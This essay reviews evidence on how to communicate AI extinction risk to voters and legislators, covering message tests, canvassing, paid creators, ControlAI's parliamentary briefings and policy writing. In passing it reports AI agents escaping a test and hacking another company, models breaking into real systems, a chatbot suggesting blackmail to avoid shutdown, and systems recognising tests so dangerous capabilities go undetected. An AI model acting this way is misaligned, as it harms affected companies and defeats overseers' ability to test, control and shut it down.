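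It makes sense that the executives were poor messengers, since Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Listeners can dismiss a warning from Altman as a sales pitch, but it is harder to dismiss a break-in that the company did not arrange.

The rounds are hard to compare, though, because the researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time. They replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants had not found true of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. They also acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Engagious gives no scores or numbers of participants, and focus groups are usually small. A randomised experiment could settle the matter cheaply by giving some people the incident, some the executives' warnings and others both.

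Engagious recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the incident, then turning to future catastrophes, and ending with specific rules. Conservatives accepted particular measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. In plain prose, the message might become:

> A lot of people worry about losing their jobs to AI, and parents worry about what chatbots say to their kids. This summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the test and hacked into another company. Neither company knew at first. Today's systems can't wipe us out, but companies are building much more capable ones, and they don't yet have a reliable way to check what those systems will aim for. Congress should make companies prove, before they release a system, that they can shut it down.

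The opening is limited to people's worries about jobs, because a sceptical reader could dispute a claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. The sentence about today's systems makes the passage less dramatic, but without it the hacking incident would seem to prove far more than it does. The request at the end should be easy to agree with, since 86% of likely voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Participants in the first dial tests supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wants support for those policies may not need the argument about extinction.

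The Seismic researchers would rely even more on present harms. They hope that anger about suicides linked to chatbots, for example, will lead legislators to require safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help prevent larger disasters. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality and wildlife grew into environmental policy. They concede that legislators might go no further than age limits for chatbots.

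Leading with a present harm is more likely to help if its remedy would also reduce the larger risk. Job loss is therefore a poor choice, even though it did best in the message test. Its obvious remedies, retraining and income support, don't make AI systems easier to control. A hacking incident leads much more naturally to safety testing. However, leading with a nearer harm may not be candid if the writer mainly fears extinction.

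### Conversations, videos and short texts

Some campaigners report that voters are now willing to discuss existential risk on the street. In spring 2026, a volunteer canvassed in Manhattan for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who favours AI safety laws. The volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020 and had never seen an issue get such a response. About nine in ten voters stayed for the full conversation about AI, and the volunteer thought four to eight conversations an hour were persuasive.

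Critics objected that these voters were not talking about existential risk. The volunteer had used phrases such as "we could lose control over it". To someone who feels powerless against employers and big companies, losing control of AI may just mean that those companies control it. Another person who often discusses AI with strangers said that the strangers do ask whether AI will take over the world, but take the question about their jobs more seriously.

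The volunteer replied that the aim was to find out whether voters were alarmed and then talk about a candidate who would do something, not to get them to agree about extinction. That aim is reasonable, but the reply concedes most of the objection. The reports are good evidence that some voters want to talk about AI, but weak evidence that they worry about extinction. They come from one keen volunteer, who canvassed a well-educated district and decided which conversations counted as persuasive. Canvassers could learn more by asking, "What do you think would happen if we lost control of it?" and writing down the answer.

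Short messages can also raise people's estimates of the risk. For the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people in 2023, before and after they watched a video or read an article. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. When asked beforehand to list three possible causes of extinction, fewer than 10% mentioned AI or robots. Afterwards, about 40% listed AI for the first time or ranked it higher.

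Some of that increase is probably just memory, because anybody who has watched a video about AI and extinction will think of AI when asked about extinction a few minutes later. The study had no comparison group and did not follow up with participants. Videos worked better than articles, but they featured Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, so the speakers' fame could explain the difference as easily as the format.

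A smaller pilot by Wilson compared four arguments: the views of experts, the tendency of AI to take its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about gradually losing control. Each of the 100 participants read one, which took about three minutes. Afterwards 79% said they had become more concerned. The story had the highest average and the argument about goals the lowest, but with about 25 people per text the differences could easily be due to chance. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who may have wanted to be encouraging. People are bad at judging how much a text has changed their minds, so measuring their concern before and after would have been better.

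These studies contradict the idea that people dismiss warnings about extinction. They are consistent with the Seismic result, because a message can raise concern and still be less compelling than one about jobs. Neither study measured whether people ranked AI higher among the country's problems, which is where the gap is largest.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of existential risk campaigns often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control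 group that read nothing.

The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences between the groups who read them would come from the content. Few studies of AI messages take this precaution.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. Whatever they had read, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, which agrees with the Seismic ranking.

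In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. The larger third experiment found a small, non-significant change in the opposite direction, so the drop was probably due to chance. Still, the paper's title is slightly stronger than its results justify. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

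Rating scales may also miss the distraction that critics have in mind. A person can rate every risk highly, but a legislature with limited time or a foundation with limited money has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following news coverage for several years.

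The argument about institutions also has gaps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and so distracts from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Even if talk of extinction did increase investment, that would not show that anyone did less about present harms. Critics would need to show, for example, that a regulator had dropped work on biased hiring software to work on loss of control instead. For somebody writing to the general public, the experiments give no good reason to leave out existential risk for fear that readers will stop caring about everything else.

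### Online creators as messengers

AI safety groups have recently started paying people who already have an audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a creator received 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of Hank Green's SciShow received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, has funded 30 projects. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course in Berkeley, required its creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

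Creators can also reach people who would never look for a video about AI safety. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, has a TikTok audience that is about 70% women, with many viewers in Britain, East Africa and the African diaspora. She talks about AI mostly in connection with work. Studies of elections since the 1940s have suggested that people take their opinions partly from those they know and like, so a familiar presenter may succeed where an unknown campaign group would not. But nobody seems to have tested this for AI by giving the same script to a creator and a campaigner.

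View counts measure attention and little else. At first, hardly anyone watched Drew Spartz's video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Then he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The change may have helped a lot, although one video proves little about titles in general. Someone who saw only the new title could also think a chatbot had killed a person, when the experiment was a simulation. Anyone who uses such a title should at least say in the first few seconds of the video that nobody was hurt.

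A paid messenger may not agree with the message. Green said that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers who learn this may trust him more for his honesty, or they may trust the sponsored episode less. Opponents of regulation have also used the funding as an argument. David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Creators should therefore say clearly who paid them, and groups that hire them should assume that a journalist will eventually report the arrangement.

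Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, used to have trouble explaining extinction risk to outsiders. He now avoids terms like "recursive self-improvement" and tells strangers in bars and airports that he thinks we might all die. They usually ask him to explain. This is only an anecdote, and Ladish is likeable and enjoys talking to strangers, but it fits the other evidence that people will listen to a blunt statement about extinction. Unlike a leaflet, a conversation also gives them a chance to ask questions.

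### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. The post received more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

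Coxon's plain prose, which used no parable or extended metaphor, does not explain why his warning drew attention. Thousands of people have written equally plain posts about extinction that few people read. Coxon had helped build the systems he was warning about. He also left two months before he would have received his shares in the company, which made it hard to call the warning marketing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems for a fourth time (*Meet Jacob Coxon*, The Free Press Journal, 2026).

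The shortest version of Coxon's warning spread the most widely, but it left out the distinction between current and future AI systems. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN current models pose no risk of extinction. He feared future systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Someone who read only the short version could try ChatGPT, find it harmless and conclude that he was wrong.

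The resignation and the events around it got people's attention. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Opinion changed much less. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll surveyed 1,277 people, so the three-point rise could be chance. Quinnipiac University found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely moved since March.

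Earlier events suggest that the type of news matters as well as the amount. The Seismic researchers looked at Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level with the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" hardly changed. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more after Adam Raine's death became news in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Someone who looks up regulation is at least closer to acting than someone who only looks up the danger, though search data can't show what people wanted or whether they did anything afterwards.

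It is too early to know whether the events of September 2026 had a lasting effect on voters' priorities. Seven weeks after Coxon resigned, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top concerns were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

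## Briefing legislators in person

Legislators can turn a warning about AI into a rule that companies have to follow, but García Martínez reports that about 80 to 85% of UK parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI when ControlAI began briefing them. Many had done no more than use ChatGPT for tasks like drafting a speech. One aide told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". Most legislators also have very little time to understand such a warning. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have no staff.

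An MP who backs a campaign may also have to explain why to a constituent or a journalist, without the campaigner there to help. Legislators are polite to visitors, so a friendly meeting is weak evidence of support. García Martínez looks instead for actions, such as introducing a colleague or signing a statement. A volunteer who lobbied congressional staff with the campaign group PauseAI also found the meetings hard to evaluate, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*.

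### Stories and facts by email

Before a briefing can take place, a legislative office has to answer an email. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what makes these offices pay attention to AI policy. Working with an AI think tank in late 2021, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six versions. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet, and the control versions only described the think tank. Each of these three kinds of email was framed in either ethical or economic terms.

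Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, both in relative terms. If 50 of every 1,000 offices sent a control email had engaged, 64 would have engaged when sent expert information and 67 when sent a story. Schiff and Schiff treat stories and facts as equally effective. The ethical and economic frames also did equally well, and they report that this held for both parties.

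The experiment measured engagement as clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. It did not measure agreement or votes, and an aide may well have done the clicking. The results are good evidence that a story does not discourage legislative offices from engaging with a technical subject. They are weaker evidence about warnings of extinction, because the stories were about a wrongful arrest and a rivalry between countries, and the emails went out a year before ChatGPT existed.

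The effect of a story may depend on whose it is. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials in which Penn State researchers emailed legislators about substance use. Legislators' offices clicked on the fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. When the sender told somebody else's story, offices were less likely to open the email, reply or click. Robert Williams's arrest was also somebody else's story, so the two sets of results seem to partly conflict, although the topics differed and the Penn State team wrote only to legislators who were already active on substance use. A researcher who changed fields because of AI risk could reasonably say so in two sentences. Neither team tested an invented story like the falconer's.

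### How ControlAI runs a briefing

By February 2026 ControlAI had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians and 14 to staff only. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 42% of these were for MPs, 35% for members of the Lords and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most lasted about 45 minutes.

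García Martínez begins with the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk and hands over the list of people who signed it. She explains who the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians then spot another name on their own ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates"). She waits until then to ask what is worrying these people and start explaining. She avoids opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction because the listener would immediately ask how, and an adviser from a campaign group lacks the standing to answer convincingly in the first minute.

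Opening a briefing with the people who have warned that AI could cause extinction changes both the messenger and the claim. It is hard to establish in a meeting that AI could cause extinction, but a parliamentarian can check on the page in front of her that these people have said so. Their warning doesn't prove the risk is real, however, and other scientists disagree. If she hears from one of them next week, she may feel that she was told only one side. The briefer can mention the disagreement in one sentence at the start.

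Some parliamentarians suspect that executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern and answers that scientists such as Hinton, who left Google to speak out, have issued the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up equity worth millions to do so. Both are good replies to a charge about motives, though sincere people can still be wrong. In City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, points out that some of the companies that say AI could destroy humanity also lobby against regulation. This reply is weaker, because executives who were only advertising would lobby against regulation too. Warnings from executives also failed to persuade conservatives in the American dial tests, so introducing the scientists first is probably safer.

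The explanation itself has to cross the inferential distance in small steps. García Martínez replaces terms such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with plain descriptions, but vocabulary is the easier half. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to. Somebody who doesn't know this will take a remark about "scheming" AI to mean that an engineer did something wrong or that the machine is evil. So she describes how developers make these systems before she mentions scheming, and sometimes says in advance that a system needn't be conscious or malicious to do it. A short version might be:

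> Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train an AI system on huge amounts of data, and it can pick up habits that nobody chose. In tests, some systems have tried to avoid being shut down, though no engineer told them to. Companies don't yet have a reliable way to find these habits before they release a system.

Each sentence depends only on the ones before it, so the listener can interrupt at the point where she stops following.

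Legislators sometimes doubt AI risk because of beliefs unrelated to technology. One parliamentarian listened to the risks and replied that if a company's AI were unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. More detail about neural networks would not have helped. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly, since most people will admit they don't. When a listener says only "that won't happen", she keeps asking why until the listener states the underlying belief.

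Parliamentarians also want to know whether their voters care. García Martínez brings polls and recent newspaper articles, and somebody usually asks to keep the articles.

### Lines that lawmakers repeat

A person can find a detailed argument persuasive in a meeting and forget it by the next day. García Martínez therefore looks for short lines that a parliamentarian can use later, such as "It's not only tools that are being developed, but also agents." An agent here is a system that carries out tasks with little human instruction.

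Articles by two supportive lawmakers suggest that they most readily repeat who gave the warning. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wrote in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) that experts, "including the very CEOs of the leading AI companies", warn that advanced AI poses a risk of extinction on par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, bases his case in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* on statements by the head of MI5, the UK's AI Security Institute and Dario Amodei. Both men might have argued from authority anyway, since politicians often do.

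Sobel's sentence also shows how a line can change when people repeat it. The 2023 statement compares only the priority the risks should get, while "on par with" compares their size. The slip is small, but an opponent could use it. Campaigners should choose a line that will still be true after a busy person shortens it.

García Martínez now tells parliamentarians earlier in ControlAI's briefings what action she is asking them to take, or at least says that she will come to it. Halfway through one explanation, a parliamentarian had stopped her and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A single backbencher can't do much about superintelligence, and the size of the problem can discourage a listener.

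### Would anybody sign the word "extinction"?

ControlAI's main request is support for a short public statement. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Its supporters ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised.

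When ControlAI showed the statement to several staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits she sometimes believed them. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it. The supporters listed with ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

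The insiders knew Parliament far better than ControlAI did, but they were wrong that nobody would sign. Their mistake is a warning against softening a message on the advice of a few well-placed people. García Martínez now asks how many people a piece of feedback comes from, and she needs much more feedback to change something central than to change a detail.

The signatures don't show that the word "extinction" helped, because ControlAI never circulated a version without it. A statement about "catastrophic risk" might have attracted more signatures, or the same ones sooner. The wording also makes the statement easier to sign. "Extinction" appears only in a sentence about what other people have said, so a cautious MP could sign without believing that AI might kill everybody. The statement's own claims are about security and regulation, which are ordinary subjects for a politician.

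### One in three, then almost half

ControlAI's reported success rate has risen. In May 2025 García Martínez wrote that one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported the campaign. A year later, lgonza and a co-author reported a rate of about 48.5% on the Effective Altruism Forum, excluding anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. By then the campaign had 125 supporters and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings.

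Roughly 60% of the later meetings appear to have led to a signature, compared with a third of the first 70. If the 48.5% rate applies to 160 meetings, about 78 people signed after a meeting (0.485 × 160), and the other 47 or so signed some other way. About 23 of those 78 would have come from the first 70 meetings, leaving 55 from the next 90. The true figure for the later meetings could be lower, because the two reports may count differently and some people from the first 70 meetings may have signed later.

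García Martínez had certainly practised, but the rate could have doubled even with the same pitch, because other things changed too. She describes growth as slow until the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, and signing felt less risky because trusted people had already done it. Constituents also wrote to their MPs, which lgonza and the co-author credit with perhaps 5 to 10 signatures. Meanwhile, sexualised deepfakes became a political issue, and AI itself kept improving.

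Legislators who give up 45 minutes to hear about AI risk are also probably more open to it than those who decline the invitation, so the results don't imply that half of all parliamentarians would sign if ControlAI met them. The 125 supporters were about 9% of the UK's parliamentarians.

The figures come from ControlAI. Its supporters' names are public, so outsiders can easily check the signatures, but they can't check how many meetings there were or which of them counted. Lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclose this and invite criticism.

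They add their own comparison with eight other British campaigns and conclude that ControlAI's was among the fastest. ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. The comparison looks different if it includes only MPs, who are harder to win over than members of the Lords because they answer to voters.

| Campaign | Time | All lawmakers | MPs | MPs per year |
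|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (superintelligence) | 16 months | 125 | about 46 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | about 5.5 years | 246 | 192 | about 35 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | about 12 months | 87 | 87 | about 87 |

Keeping pace with a climate campaign is still impressive for a campaign on an issue that few MPs had heard of. The People's Pledge started with well-connected leaders, a sympathetic press and 61% public support for a referendum. But comparing the campaigns doesn't show whether ControlAI's way of explaining the risk was good, because they differed in almost every other way.

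To find out how much its pitch matters, ControlAI would need to compare it with a second one. It could toss a coin before each meeting to decide whether to open with the signatories or with the danger itself. But with 160 meetings, it could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 22 percentage points or more.

### Briefings with a comparison group

Experiments on other subjects show why a comparison matters. In 2015 the political scientist Adam Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a southern US state legislature. He told Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that he prepared briefings on 16 bills and discussed four of them, chosen at random, with each of about 75 legislators. A one-page report and about 15 minutes of conversation for all four bills had a modest effect. For every 20 legislators he briefed, about one more cosponsored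 a bill.

The information also spread between office mates. Legislators in that building shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat in the same room. With a second year of data, Zelizer estimated that briefing a legislator affected the office mate about 60% as much as the legislator. The bills were mostly uncontroversial ones about veterans, and he expects less spillover on contested issues. Still, the result fits García Martínez's description of interest spreading between colleagues, and it is a reason to treat assistants as part of the audience.

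In the second year, an outside advocate, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well, gave some of the briefings. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) compares him with a member of the caucus's staff who gave other legislators the same information. Legislators cosponsored a bill 16.3% of the time without a briefing, 26.7% after a briefing from the staff member, and 13.5% after one from the advocate.

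Judging by the comparison group, the advocate's briefings probably won no cosponsors. If he had kept only his own records, he could have claimed that about one in seven briefings won a cosponsor.

Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the raw percentages suggest, because the staff member happened to brief people more often on bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this reduces the estimated effect of his briefings to 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. In three further experiments, professional lobbyists emailed legislators in another state about education funding. These experiments found no effect on whether the legislators tweeted their support.

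ControlAI's outreach, by contrast, must have produced most of the signatures, because hardly anybody would sign a statement that nobody had shown them. But nobody knows how many would have signed if ControlAI had simply asked, without the 45 minutes of explanation.

### Congressional staff in 2023

Akash Wasil held about 50 to 70 meetings with US congressional staff in May and June 2023, while working at the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus (Wasil's pseudonym) and hath, describes the meetings. Wasil had little policy experience and got the meetings by sending a short email to technology staffers across Congress.

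Most of the people Wasil met didn't dismiss extinction as science fiction, though he had expected them to. They told him they had many other priorities and badly wanted somebody to explain AI to them. They asked what a large language model was and how many companies built the most advanced ones. Some were already worried about something like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

Worrying about extinction rarely led staffers to do anything. Many told Wasil they were glad that somebody else was working on it. Setting priorities is part of their job, yet they showed the same gap between belief and priority that polls find among voters. About 10% of offices were considering a leading role on AI legislation. Wasil counted around four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction and could help a bill along, and he thinks finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.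 If he is right, the average reaction to a briefing matters less than finding the few people who will act.

The staffers wanted something they could use, and many asked whether he had draft legislation. He did not. His written proposals, a response to a government consultation, ran to more than 20 pages. Halfway through the trip he started bringing a single printed page, and he says that next time he would bring both that page and a short draft bill from the start.

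Wasil also held back on the most alarming risks, usually mentioning loss of control and superintelligence within a longer list of dangers. He later wished he had emphasised them more. The signatures ControlAI collected give some support to that view, though they came from another country and mostly two or more years later. In 2023 nobody had shown that a large group of lawmakers would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

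### A House roundtable in 2026

By 2026, some members of Congress were raising AI risk themselves. On 16 April, a House Oversight subcommittee held an informal discussion with AI executives, academics and other experts, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anybody on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

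His colleagues had quite different concerns, and a speaker prepared to discuss only loss of control could not have addressed most of them. One worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about pornographic images of real people. A Virginia Republican feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force, while an Arizona Democrat objected to how the administration was using AI in the war with Iran. Eric Burlison of Missouri compared one company's factory technology to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

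Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the lawmakers, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research. Whatever its merits, that is a good answer in form: it is direct, takes a few seconds, and ends with something Congress can do. An expert who is more worried than Atkinson needs a reply that is just as short:

> Today's systems won't destroy us, but I think much more capable ones could. Companies are trying to build them and can't yet reliably check what goals the systems will pursue. Congress should make companies prove they can control a system before they release it.

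Starting by explaining how neural networks work would be a mistake here, though it is often the right way to begin a briefing. Crane asked a question that most people could answer yes or no, and he would probably take a lecture as an evasion.

### From signatures to a bill

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, one of ControlAI's supporters, went further than signing and introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that the bill defines superintelligence by what it could do to UK security, such as neutralising or getting around the human authorities. This definition suits legislators because they can understand the threat without knowing how the system works. In October more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation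 is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that once politicians treat AI as a security issue, they become more willing to accept the economic cost of restricting it.

None of this is law. Sobel's is a private member's bill, a type that rarely passes, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further without government backing. Ministers also hear mostly from industry. Lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

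The bill followed a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into real companies, so the briefings are not the only explanation for the recent interest. Official warnings have also become blunter. Burnham has told a committee of MPs that AI is at a "tipping point", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He cited the AI Security Institute, which believes, without being certain, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

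Someone briefing a British MP can now open by quoting the prime minister instead of listing company heads. Choosing whom to quote is harder in Washington. President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, so a British warning may carry little weight with his party. Miotti's organisation has been sharing a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* instead quotes Vice-President JD Vance, whose advice to AI companies is "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

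## Writing statements and reports for policymakers

A legislator convinced by a briefing still has to persuade people who weren't there, usually with only a document to give them. An official will read it, and so may a lawyer and someone from the finance ministry looking for reasons to reject the proposal. None of them can ask the campaigner who wrote it what she meant. Most conventions of policy writing make sense as ways to answer the questions these readers would ask.

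### From campaign prose to policy prose

Policy writers put the conclusion first because a busy reader may stop after one paragraph. They name their sources so that an official can check a claim and say where it came from if a minister challenges it. They separate what researchers have established from what researchers only suspect. They list the options, usually including no change, because someone will propose each of them anyway. They also ask for something the reader has the power to do, such as asking a civil servant to draft a testing requirement rather than to stop a race between AI companies.

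A campaign leaflet might contain this paragraph:

> AI companies are racing to build machines smarter than any of us, and they don't know how to control them. They run safety tests, but the machines can tell when they're being tested. Experts say this could end in human extinction. We can't let a handful of executives gamble with our children's lives. The government has to act now.

Written for a British minister, it might become:

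> The government should require developers of the most capable AI systems to give the AI Security Institute access for testing at least 30 days before release. Developers' own tests are becoming less reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Experts disagree about whether future systems could escape human control and whether human extinction is plausible. Ministers could keep testing voluntary, which is cheap but lets a company refuse. They could instead require access by law, or also let the Institute delay a release, although there is no agreement yet on what result should justify a delay. We recommend requiring access, which would help settle what that result should be.

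The second version keeps the claim about extinction and adds the disagreement about it. It drops "racing" and "gamble" because they describe motives, which an official can't check. It also leaves out the children, and a minister who saw only this version might not realise that its writer is frightened.

Rewriting the paragraph also changed its content. People who want a ban and people who want more testing can both agree that the government has to act, but the minister's version has to propose a specific policy, and some of them won't support it. The new version also exposes a weak point, because an alert official will ask why a system that recognises a company's tests wouldn't recognise the Institute's. Outside testers have less reason to overlook a warning sign, but that only partly answers the question, so the writer should think it through beforehand.

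A brief that follows all these conventions may still change few minds. In *What Difference Does a Policy Brief Make?* (2012), Beynon and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with a brief on whether farming projects improve children's nutrition. The brief did little to change existing opinions, but it helped some readers who had no opinion form one that fitted the evidence. Adding an opinion piece by a well-known researcher made no clear difference to beliefs, though it made readers more likely to tell others about the brief. Although nutrition is a much less emotive subject than extinction, the result is mildly encouraging for AI, because many legislators know too little about AI to have firm views.

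### The one-sentence statement

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 breaks most of these conventions. Its single sentence calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Governments already have laws, budgets and agencies for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so the comparison gives "priority" a concrete meaning and presents AI as a similarly serious risk. The word "other" is easy to miss, but it assumes that AI is a societal-scale risk, which a sceptic would dispute.

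The one-sentence statement gives no probability or date and proposes no measure that anyone could carry out, which is probably why such different people could sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, but none of them had signed an open letter two months earlier that asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

Officials found the sentence easy to reuse. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed in November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, was more guarded. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. Critics objected that the extinction statement drew attention away from present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on the public mostly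 did not find this effect.

A survey of Americans gives a better idea of why people disagreed with the statement. In an earlier poll by the same researchers, 59% had agreed with it and 26% had disagreed. This time they asked 1,101 people to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, so one comment could fall under several themes.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
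|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable enough | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Many of those who cited other priorities denied that AI was as serious as pandemics or nuclear war. The comparison to these risks gives the statement authority, but it also gave people something to dispute. Some of them might well support rules for AI, since they were objecting to how it was ranked against other risks. Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people were more likely than older people to cite other priorities (43% versus 28%).

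Only about ten people mentioned science fiction, the objection that campaigners seem to fear most. But some of those who flatly denied that AI could cause extinction may have had it in mind, and people often give reasons they thought of only after deciding. Showing half of a sample the statement without the comparison would reveal whether the comparison helps more than it hurts. The respondents were members of the public, so a separate test would be needed to find out whether officials react the same way.

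### The *International AI Safety Report*

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* differs from the statement in almost every respect. It is about 220 pages long and recommends no policy, which makes it easier for experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, to advise on the same text. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch, the report's chair argues that progress in AI is outpacing the means of managing its risks, which leaves policymakers to decide how to respond. Speaking for himself, he adds that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest. It is worth keeping evidence and advocacy in separate documents, because a reader who rejects the advice can still use the evidence.

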